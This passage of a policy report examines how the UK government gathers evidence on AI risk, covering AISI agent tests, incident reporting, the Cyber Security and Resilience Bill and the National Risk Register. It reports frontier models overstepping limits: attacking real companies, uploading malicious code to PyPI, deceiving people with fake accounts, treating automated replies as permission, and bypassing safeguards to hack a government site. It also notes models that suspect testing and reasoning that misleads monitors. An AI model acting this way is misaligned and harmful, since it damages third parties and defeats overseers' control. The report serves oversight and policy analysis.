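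| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
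| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage, mainly because of obstacles such as a failure to open an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have succeeded, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often.

In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs, but in only four of 49 when the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". Asking for permission makes an agent safer only if someone is there to answer. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

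The main weakness of the Astra result is that the model often recognised the simulation. In the October runs, it wrote in 89% of cases that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. However, Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. It once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Either way, the attacks broke the rules of the task. AISI had again switched off the developer's safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

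Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or because they suspected a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

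AISI's caution looks sensible. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations. In AISI's scenarios, the rate for delivering malicious code was 0.3%. The two tests counted different things, but a gap this wide means a low score on one set of scenarios is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

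### What AISI changed, and what the case shows

AISI's cyber tests no longer include open internet access as standard, according to Anthropic. AISI has also introduced monitoring during evaluations. In August it promised to check that every task could be solved by the intended route, and on 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. That month AISI (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring test environments to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

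These controls may cause tests to understate what a model could do for real attackers, who have internet access. AISI hopes to keep its ranges realistic by using fine-grained controls instead of removing access entirely. If the controls are too strict, the tests will be safer but give less warning.

Monitoring could fail too, especially if it relies on reading a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI was sharing the records with METR in October for an independent review.

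The July case is strong evidence that a frontier model can deceive real people without being told to, in order to complete an ordinary task. It cannot show how often that would happen in a company that uses agents for routine work, with filters on and clearer instructions. The simulations make it less likely that the incident was a fluke, but they cover only hacking challenges.

The case reflects less well on the government's ability to detect such behaviour. AISI took about three days to notice it, even though the agents were on its own machines and it kept full records of what they did. It would have far less information about an agent running anywhere else. AISI also had to search about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

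## Incident reports and the monitoring of AI in use

Incident reports and monitoring of models in use can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic, for example, had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the rules. Its models encountered that situation by accident and attacked real companies.

Evidence from incident reports and monitoring arrives only after something has happened, and only if somebody notices it and tells a person who can act. It is most useful for cyber attacks and loss of control, where smaller events are likely to come before a catastrophe. These include near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

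Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes several near misses at HelmGuard, the company where Miller is chief technology officer. Some of HelmGuard's AI agents changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software without approval. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. All this happened 50 to 100 steps into a task, and Miller thinks nobody would have noticed without monitoring of the agents.

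### Where the evidence comes from

The most detailed reports come from AI developers, who hold records of what their agents did and often of the written reasoning behind it. As of early December 2026, no British law specifically required developers to report model misbehaviour, although general duties, such as the duty to report leaks of personal data, might apply. The government therefore depends on what developers find and choose to disclose. AISI also attacks AI companies' internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses, and published some early lessons from this work in July.

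Developers' records are especially important because some of the most serious incidents began inside AI companies, where a government that monitored only public use of chatbots would miss them. After the summer's events, AISI warned that capable agents could cause harm during internal research, not only when people misuse a released model, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*.

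The NCSC, which hears from organisations under attack, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Organisations in several sectors reported "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and adapt its next attempt. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the frameworks gave them no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

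The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may reflect better recognition, because victims cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI, and the NCSC published guidance that month on how these frameworks operate. But better recognition alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

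The reports also give a rough idea of how much warning AISI's tests provide. AISI announced in April that a model had taken over a simulated company network for the first time, and the NCSC's reports began to increase about five months later. The comparison is loose, since the attackers may have used other models and did not need such advanced skills.

The NCSC also runs a free service called Early Warning. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC checks them against information about malicious activity from public, commercial and private sources. It alerts the organisation if, for example, one of its computers appears to contain malware or exposes a vulnerable service to the internet. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, promoted a pledge that asks companies to join Early Warning.

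Early Warning can help an organisation stop an attack before it does much damage, but the NCSC did not build it to detect AI risks. It launched the service in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Early Warning would send the same alert whether a person or an AI agent had planted malware, so its alerts cannot show that agents are becoming more dangerous. It would also probably miss an agent that worked through legitimate websites, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub during AISI's July incident.

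AISI has tried a different approach, which does not depend on anything going wrong. In spring 2026 it published an analysis of 177,000 AI agent tools, which are pieces of software that let an agent do things such as search a database or send an email. It wanted to learn what tasks people are giving to agents. This kind of monitoring could show, before any accident happens, that people are connecting agents to payment systems or industrial equipment. But it does not show whether agents are causing harm, because the existence of a tool does not show how an agent behaves when using it.

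For biological threats, the equivalent is biosurveillance, the search for unusual disease in sources such as laboratory results, hospital records and sewage. In October 2026 the government promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to help spot biological threats and track their spread, The Straits Times reported. Faster detection could save many lives, even though it comes after an attack. If infections doubled every three days, for example, finding the disease nine days sooner would mean an eighth as many cases to deal with.

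However, biosurveillance detects diseases, not the models that may have helped to make them. An unusual virus in a sewage sample would not show whether its maker had used a chatbot, or which one. The lab will speed up the response to an attack, but it will not warn officials that a model has become able to assist one.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to come to light

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how slowly this evidence can arrive, although several of the dates are missing:

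| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | Exact date unknown | July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside companies | January | August | September |
| Three other Anthropic incidents | Exact dates unknown | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian government website | Unknown | Unknown | September |
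| Attack on the Department for Work and Pensions | Date of entry unknown | 26 November | 27 November |

It is also unknown whether OpenAI and Anthropic first told the British government about their incidents before the public heard of them or at the same time.

In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The exchanges went on for several days before anyone noticed. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

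OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Two Anthropic models harmed real systems during tests. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model, and it released Mythos 5 in June, so the PyPI attack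 probably went unnoticed for at least several weeks.

The first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

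Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, even though it had complete records and a strong reason to look. On AISI's trend of doubling every 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon for hacking would have nearly tripled in that time.

The January case is also a good argument for reporting incidents that seem minor. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents. If someone had spotted the open internet connection in January, Anthropic could have checked the partner's other tests and might have prevented the later attacks.

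When companies disclose an incident quickly, their first account may be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said its models appeared to have believed that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had played down evidence that the internet was real. An official who read only the July report would have worried about faulty test environments but not about the models themselves. Any reporting system therefore needs to let companies send an early account and correct it later.

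Less is known about the Australian intrusion. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked a government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that the agent had been in the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. He put the delay at months, but this cannot be checked without the date of the intrusion. ITPro reported that Narayan called a similar attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable".

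The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came to light much faster. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that staff detected it on a Thursday night, the department announced disruption the next day, and on the Saturday it confirmed that the attack was deliberate. Two days later, Burnham said AI tools appeared to have played a part. The attackers may have been inside the network for some time before that Thursday, but the problem was obvious once services were going offline.

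An agent that copies data, or tries and fails to get into a system, causes no such disruption. AISI took about three days to notice its own incident in July, and made it public a week later. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven of the roughly eight months before it was disclosed, so a strict reporting deadline would have brought disclosure forward by a few weeks at most.

Monitoring agents as they work could save far more time. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents and can block it. But Anthropic built the monitors after it knew what to look for, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

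### How incident information reaches AISI

In March 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms AISI had for receiving systematic information about incidents involving autonomous AI systems in critical national infrastructure. If an agent misbehaved at a power company, for example, the incident would give AISI evidence about loss of control that it could not get from its own tests.

Narayan replied nine days later that working closely with developers allowed AISI and the developers to share information, and that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Narayan said AISI passed what it learned to government departments to help them protect infrastructure, and also mentioned the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research.

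The minister named no mechanism of the kind the MP had asked about. He or she described information passing between AISI and developers, and from AISI to departments, but not from infrastructure operators to AISI. The answer did not rule out such a route, and the NCSC may pass on some reports informally. But the minister would presumably have mentioned a systematic route if there were one.

In 2024, Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, recommended that the technology department, DSIT, build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The database would start with whichever gap the people consulted thought most urgent, and might eventually collect reports from all UK regulators. A single database would make it easier to notice when a hospital, a bank and a water company had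 the same problem with the same model. DSIT no longer exists, so another body would now have to run the database.

The science committee raised the subject again after the Hugging Face attack. In a letter of 4 September published by the House of Commons, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. She also asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models properly before release. She asked for an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. It is unclear whether Narayan replied.

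Employees are another possible source, since they may know of incidents that their company has not disclosed. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers in Britain who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including risks to health and safety, and a confidentiality agreement cannot override it. Workers qualify for this protection most easily if they go to their employer or to a body on an official list, made up mostly of regulators with a defined field. AI has no regulator of its own, so an engineer worried about a model that deceives its testers may not know where to go. Many of the people who know most about such risks also work in the United States, where the Act generally does not apply.

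### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the government's main opportunity to require incident reports. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, the bill updates 2018 regulations to protect services such as electricity, water and the NHS from cyber attack. It also covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that skimped on security would face larger fines.

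At first the government did not want the reporting rules to mention AI. When an MP proposed amendments on AI incidents in February 2026, the minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records. The MP withdrew the amendments.

The minister's argument makes some sense, because a hospital that loses its computers needs the same help whether a person or an AI agent attacked it. But reporting rules based on damage, such as the number of people affected, leave out near misses. An agent that escapes its restrictions but happens to cause no damage may be a more important warning than a conventional attack that takes a website down for a day.

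By the autumn the government had changed its position. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan announced that amendments to the bill would help protect organisations from loss of control and AI-powered attacks. He said they would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and making sure serious AI incidents could be properly reviewed.

The government's press release was more tentative. It said that ministers would explore strengthening the bill and look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services would help work out the details.

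The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. The amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

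The resulting clause lets the government gather information about an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, and that most companies do not know what their agents are doing. When MPs debated the clause in late November, Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident it would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. Miller also says that near misses like HelmGuard's would still be reported voluntarily, if at all. If so, the bill falls short of what Narayan promised in October.

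The bill was still not law at the start of December 2026. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that the government introduced it on 12 November 2025, the Commons first passed it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee began to examine it on 1 September. The Lords then added the AI clause, which sent the bill back to the Commons. If models' time horizon for hacking doubled every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend, it would have grown about sixfold between the bill's introduction and the start of December. The detailed rules on AI incidents will take longer than the bill.

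The bill's scope also has gaps. As it stood, the 24-hour rule might not have applied to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the most prominent suspected AI-enabled attack on Britain so far. After the attack, 10 Downing Street promised a further amendment that would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. The bill leaves out the food sector as well. According to The Korea Times, some British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight when hackers attacked software used by supermarkets across Europe. A food company in that position might have no duty to report the incident.

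### Whether developers should have to report

The Ada Lovelace Institute is mainly concerned about who would have to report incidents. Nuala Polo told ITPro that even incident reporting, the most modest of the October proposals, was only under consideration. She added that it might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

The summer's incidents support her view. The owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious software may not have known that an AI agent had written it, and Anthropic uncovered the incident by searching its own records. An operator can report a break-in, but usually only the developer can say that its agent was responsible, what instructions the agent had and whether it has done the same thing elsewhere.

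Requiring developers to report incidents would not be enough by itself. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer, its developer never sees the attack, and the victim may be the only one who can report it. Reports from operators are therefore better for detecting misuse, and reports from developers are better for detecting loss of control.

Polo spoke before the government tabled its amendment, which may reach further than she feared. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that a foreign developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests of its models and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objected that these powers were very broad and that Parliament had little time to examine them.

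Even on Smith's reading, the link to an essential service matters. The clause might cover a model that caused trouble at a British power company, but it seems less likely to cover an agent that escaped from a test in California and attacked a company outside the bill's scope. The Hugging Face attack, which led to much of the pressure for the clause, was of the second kind.

Security companies broadly welcomed incident reporting but wanted to know its limits. Swaelens said its success would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as a "frontier" model and how the government defined an incident. He also argued that reporting would achieve little unless companies monitored their agents at work. The seven-month delay at Anthropic supports his argument, though Manifold Security might profit from a monitoring requirement. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, another security company,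 supported the government's focus on reporting but warned against heavy-handed regulation that would make Britain less competitive.

Defining a reportable incident is a practical problem as well as a legal one. If every unexpected action by an agent counts as a near miss, a large company might have thousands a day, and officials could overlook the few that matter. Counting only actions that nearly caused a disaster would require companies to judge how close they came, which they have an obvious reason to understate. One possible rule would cover any case in which an agent got outside the system its operator had confined it to, or attacked someone without permission, whatever the damage. It would have covered all the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and left much less room for argument about severity.

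The government argues that legal duties on developers could deprive Britain of access to the best models. When Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was asked on 6 December about forcing companies to allow independent testing, he said the UK might lose access to models developed in the United States and China, Nation.Cymru reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. In his view, having "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having every company present but no regulation. Losing access would also leave British defenders with weaker tools than some attackers have.

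Some evidence suggests that access is sensitive to regulation. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU, where regulation is stricter. However, the gap between the UK and the EU is fairly small, and differences in regulation may not explain all of it.

Reynolds's argument is also much stronger against compulsory testing than against incident reporting. Testing can delay a release and requires a company to hand over an unreleased model. Reporting a past incident does neither, though it may embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. In October, Donald Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If American companies have to prepare these reports for their own government, requiring them to send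 Britain a copy would be unlikely to drive them away.

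## Expert judgement: risk registers, scenarios and forecasts

Tests and incident reports describe what models have already done, but ministers also have to plan for events that have never happened, such as a biological attack prepared with a chatbot's help. The government asks experts how likely such events are and how bad they could be. It records their answers in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified and covers the most serious risks to the UK, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. An entry in the assessment gives those with access a scenario to plan for.

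### How a risk enters the assessment

Officials choose the risks by consulting experts from government, the scientific community and outside organisations. Each risk's lead department estimates how likely the event is and how much harm it would do, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The department starts from a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations.

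The government set out the scoring method in *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). Likelihood means the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attack, because those threats change faster. Departments estimate the likelihood of a flood or an accident from data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, they weigh up whether anyone intends to carry it out, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. They then turn the percentage into a score:

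| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario happening in the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

Departments also score the impact from 1 to 5 by combining scores for seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths, so 2,000 deaths and two million deaths get the same score. The scale works well enough for comparing storms with rail crashes, but it cannot distinguish a disaster from the far larger catastrophes that some people fear from AI.

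Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the department's work. They look for uncertain or inconsistent judgements and point out long-term trends the department may have missed. Each score also has a confidence rating.

Even so, scores for familiar risks can be badly wrong. Officials raised the impact score for a failure of water infrastructure from 1, the lowest score, in the 2025 register to 5 in the 2026 register, because further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. Scores for less familiar risks, such as attacks that use AI, should therefore have wide margins of error.

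### AI's place in the register

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported that the government described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute" risks, such as more misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. The 2025 edition used much the same wording, but models changed a good deal more over those years. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by the end of 2025, according to AISI.

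The 2025 passage on AI is in a short discussion of chronic risks, the government's term for long-running challenges that do damage gradually. An acute risk is a sudden event that needs an emergency response. The government stopped including chronic risks in the register after 2020 and now covers them separately, without likelihood or impact scores.

The UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, with a four-page entry on AI. The entry covers bias, fraud, disinformation, job losses and cyber attacks, and mentions that someone might use frontier AI to design biological weapons. It also raises the possibility that AI will advance faster than safety measures, but does not explicitly mention loss of control.

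The entry's only figure for the speed of change is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. The figure came from a 2023 government review, so it was already two years old. At that rate, developers would be using 64 to 256 times as much computing power after 24 months, but an official could not tell from this what the models could do, such as whether one had become able to take over a company's network. The government plans to publish its next analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

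On 20 February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied five days later but did not say whether it would. He said the government kept every risk in the register under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that DSIT had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

Officials had therefore put such scenarios in writing by early 2026. It is unclear whether independent panels had reviewed them, or whether any other department had to plan for them. Another MP asked that month how adequate the government considered its risk modelling for frontier AI. Narayan replied that AISI's role included making the evaluation of AI risks more rigorous, but did not say whether the modelling was adequate. In another answer that day, Narayan said the government was preparing for the possibility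 of very rapid progress. Burnham broke up DSIT that summer, so its AI risk register needed a new owner.

The government published the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) put the number of new risks at seven, which matches the list in the government's companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026):

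- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure, based on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

Defence Online and the Business Continuity Institute (in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, 2026) also listed a cyber attack on police systems, which may be part of the criminal justice entry.

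None of the seven is about AI itself. The government wrote in the guide that it continues to monitor how AI affects the risks in the register. It gave the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and more efficient and lowering the barrier to entry. It also gave AI as an example of a chronic risk. Loss of control does not appear in the guide's account of what changed or in its list of the most significant risks.

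The National Risk Register lists cyber attacks and biological or chemical attacks as acute risks, but these entries cover the attack and its effects, whether or not the attacker used AI. The new cyber attacks on water, data and police systems each have a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a "moderate" impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Moderate means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

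In the water scenario, an attacker uses destructive software to cut a single water company off from its control systems, and recovery takes several months. If AI agents made it practical to attack ten companies at once, officials would need to rewrite the scenario as well as raise their estimate of its likelihood.

### What fast growth means for a two-year score

AISI's estimates of how fast models' time horizon for hacking is growing offer a way to test whether this method can keep up. Over the two assessment periods, AISI's two doubling times would multiply the horizon by these amounts:

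| Doubling time | Over 24 months (malicious risks) | Over 60 months (accidents and natural hazards) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 | about 180 |
| 4.7 months | about 34 | about 7,000 |

AISI has measured each trend for less than five years, so the last column shows how fast the uncertainty grows and is not a forecast.

Capability is only one of the things departments weigh up when they judge how likely an attack is, so a time horizon 34 times as long does not make an attack 34 times as likely. A hostile state that can already shut down a water company may hold back because it fears retaliation, and a better model would not change that. The company can also use new models to find and fix its own weaknesses.

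Growth matters most when it takes attackers past a threshold. In a hypothetical example, an attack takes an expert 20 hours, and models can reliably manage tasks of one hour. That length must double about 4.3 times to reach 20 hours. Models would get there in almost three years if each doubling takes eight months, but in about 20 months, within the two-year period, if each takes 4.7 months.

Suppose the chance of the attack is 0.1% a month while only human experts can carry it out, and 2% a month once models can. A department that assumes models will not improve would put the two-year chance at 2.4%, a score of 3. A department that expects models to gain this ability after 20 months would put it at 9.6%, a score of 4. A year later, if no attack had happened, the chance over the following two years would be 28%, a score of 5. The second department's score would be out of date within a year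 even though its forecast was right.

A two-year period can therefore work if departments allow for AI progress and rescore the risk often. The government used to reassess its risks together before each new edition of the register, but now updates individual risks as the evidence changes.

The public scores have changed less than the technology. The general entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure scored 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact in both the 2025 register and the July 2026 edition. At least a year passed between the two, and on AISI's faster trend the time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year.

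The likelihood could have risen a lot without changing the score, because a score of 4 covers 5% to 25%. The entry is also an average of several attack scenarios, which the government groups together to protect sensitive details. Better defences may also have offset better attackers. Readers of the register cannot tell which explanation is right, so the unchanged score is poor evidence that the danger has stayed the same.

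### Whether loss of control needs its own scenario

Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense because AI affects many other risks, from fraud to biological attack, which a single entry could not cover. Emergency planners also prepare for consequences more than causes. A hospital needs the same backup generator whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent has cut off its power. Whenever departments update an acute risk, they must show how chronic risks affect it, so AI still has some influence on the acute scores.

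Loss of control would also be hard to score. Officials would have to estimate the percentage likelihood of something that has never happened on a large scale. Their method for attacks starts with the attacker's intent, but an AI agent might cause serious damage while trying to finish an ordinary task. If officials classed this as an accident, they would have to assess its likelihood over a five-year period, even though AI changes within months.

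However, the case for calling loss of control a chronic risk is much weaker than it is for AI in general. If an agent copied itself across rented servers and nobody could stop it, the government would face the kind of sudden emergency it defines as acute. Cloud companies, the developer and foreign governments might all have to act within hours, which plans for a power cut or an ordinary cyber attack may not cover. Without an entry in the register, no department has a clear duty under this system to write a plan.

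A risk doesn't need a precedent to be in the register, which already includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a catastrophic impact. Officials could also keep AI as a chronic risk and add an acute scenario for an agent that nobody can stop, much as they treat climate change as a chronic risk and list floods and heatwaves as acute ones.

The case for an acute scenario grew stronger eleven days after the register came out, when agents in AISI's own tests began acting against real people. The October Budget included money for a National Agentic Security Unit, which suggests that ministers now take this kind of emergency seriously, whatever its place in the register.

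The classified assessment may already contain such a scenario. The UK Government acknowledges in its guide that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas, so the public documents are only weak evidence of what officials are planning for. Local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other local responders, can use the classified version. Most businesses have to rely on the public one, so a cloud company cannot prepare for a scenario that the government has not shown it.

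In a report, Parliament's joint committee on national security told the government to avoid being "unduly opaque" about security. The committee was particularly concerned about China, but the same criticism could apply to AI.

### Scenarios, research reviews and surveys

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, helped the Cabinet Office write the Chronic Risks Analysis. Where the government had no suitable scenarios, the two held workshops to develop them. They also explained how other organisations could run their own workshops. In these, people from different parts of an organisation imagine how several trends might combine, then work through the consequences two to three years ahead, three to five years ahead and beyond.

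One of the UK Government's examples begins with criminals using AI to design ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Companies try to hire more cyber defence staff, but there are too few skilled people, and many companies remain vulnerable. The method gives no probabilities, so nobody can check its accuracy later. It is more useful for finding weak points, such as the shortage of staff. For AI, the first step of two to three years is probably too long, since time horizons would grow at least 34-fold in that time on AISI's faster trend.

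For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts instead review published research for governments. The report treats loss of control as hypothetical, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

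A review can draw on far more evidence than a single test, but it is only as current as the research it covers. The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents. People could still stop the agents in those incidents once they noticed them, so the incidents do not contradict the report's judgement, but they show that an agent can cause trouble outside a test well before it can escape human control permanently.

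Expert surveys provide percentages, which scenarios and reviews often lack. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the rest of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. For 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10% or more if current trends continued. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These outcomes are very different, since a series of cyber attacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

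*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, published in The Strategist by an Australian policy institute, put the chance of losing control of an AI system in the next five years at 10% to 20%. This would score 4 for likelihood in the UK's register. If officials also judged the impact catastrophic, loss of control would appear next to a pandemic among the register's most serious risks.

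These percentages are much less reliable than a flood forecast, which draws on long records of past floods. People who choose to study AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts, and experts who see one another's answers can come to agree without new evidence. The surveys are better evidence that many specialists take these dangers seriously than that 10% is the right figure.

### Checking the NCSC's forecasts

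The NCSC's assessments combine classified intelligence with evidence from industry and academic research. They express probability in terms that have fixed meanings across British intelligence assessment. "Almost certain" means 95% to 100%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "likely" 55% to 75%.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. Soon after those two years ended, Britain was seeing a record number of serious cyber incidents, with nationally significant attacks several times a week, as Alexander Martin reported in The Record.

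The forecast was therefore right about the direction, but it is much less clear that AI was responsible. Officials attributed most of the nationally significant attacks to hostile states, which may or may not have used AI. The NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but that rise did not begin until September 2026. The headline forecast also included no figure for the increase, so even a small rise would have made it correct.

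A numerical forecast would be easier to check. The NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly. If the NCSC published an expected range for next year, people could test its judgement against the actual total. However, that total would also depend on how many victims reported attacks and on what hostile states decided to do.

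NCSC published its next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It described attackers as almost certainly using AI to support their existing tactics, such as researching victims and developing malware, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. This fits the attacks of autumn 2026 well, since they mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply.

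In 2026 the NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. "Likely" means at least 55%, whereas the register gives cyber attacks on infrastructure a likelihood of 5% to 25% over two years. Both estimates can be right, because the register scores severe worst cases and most attacks do much less damage. But a business that read only the register could easily conclude that it was unlikely to face an AI-assisted attack.

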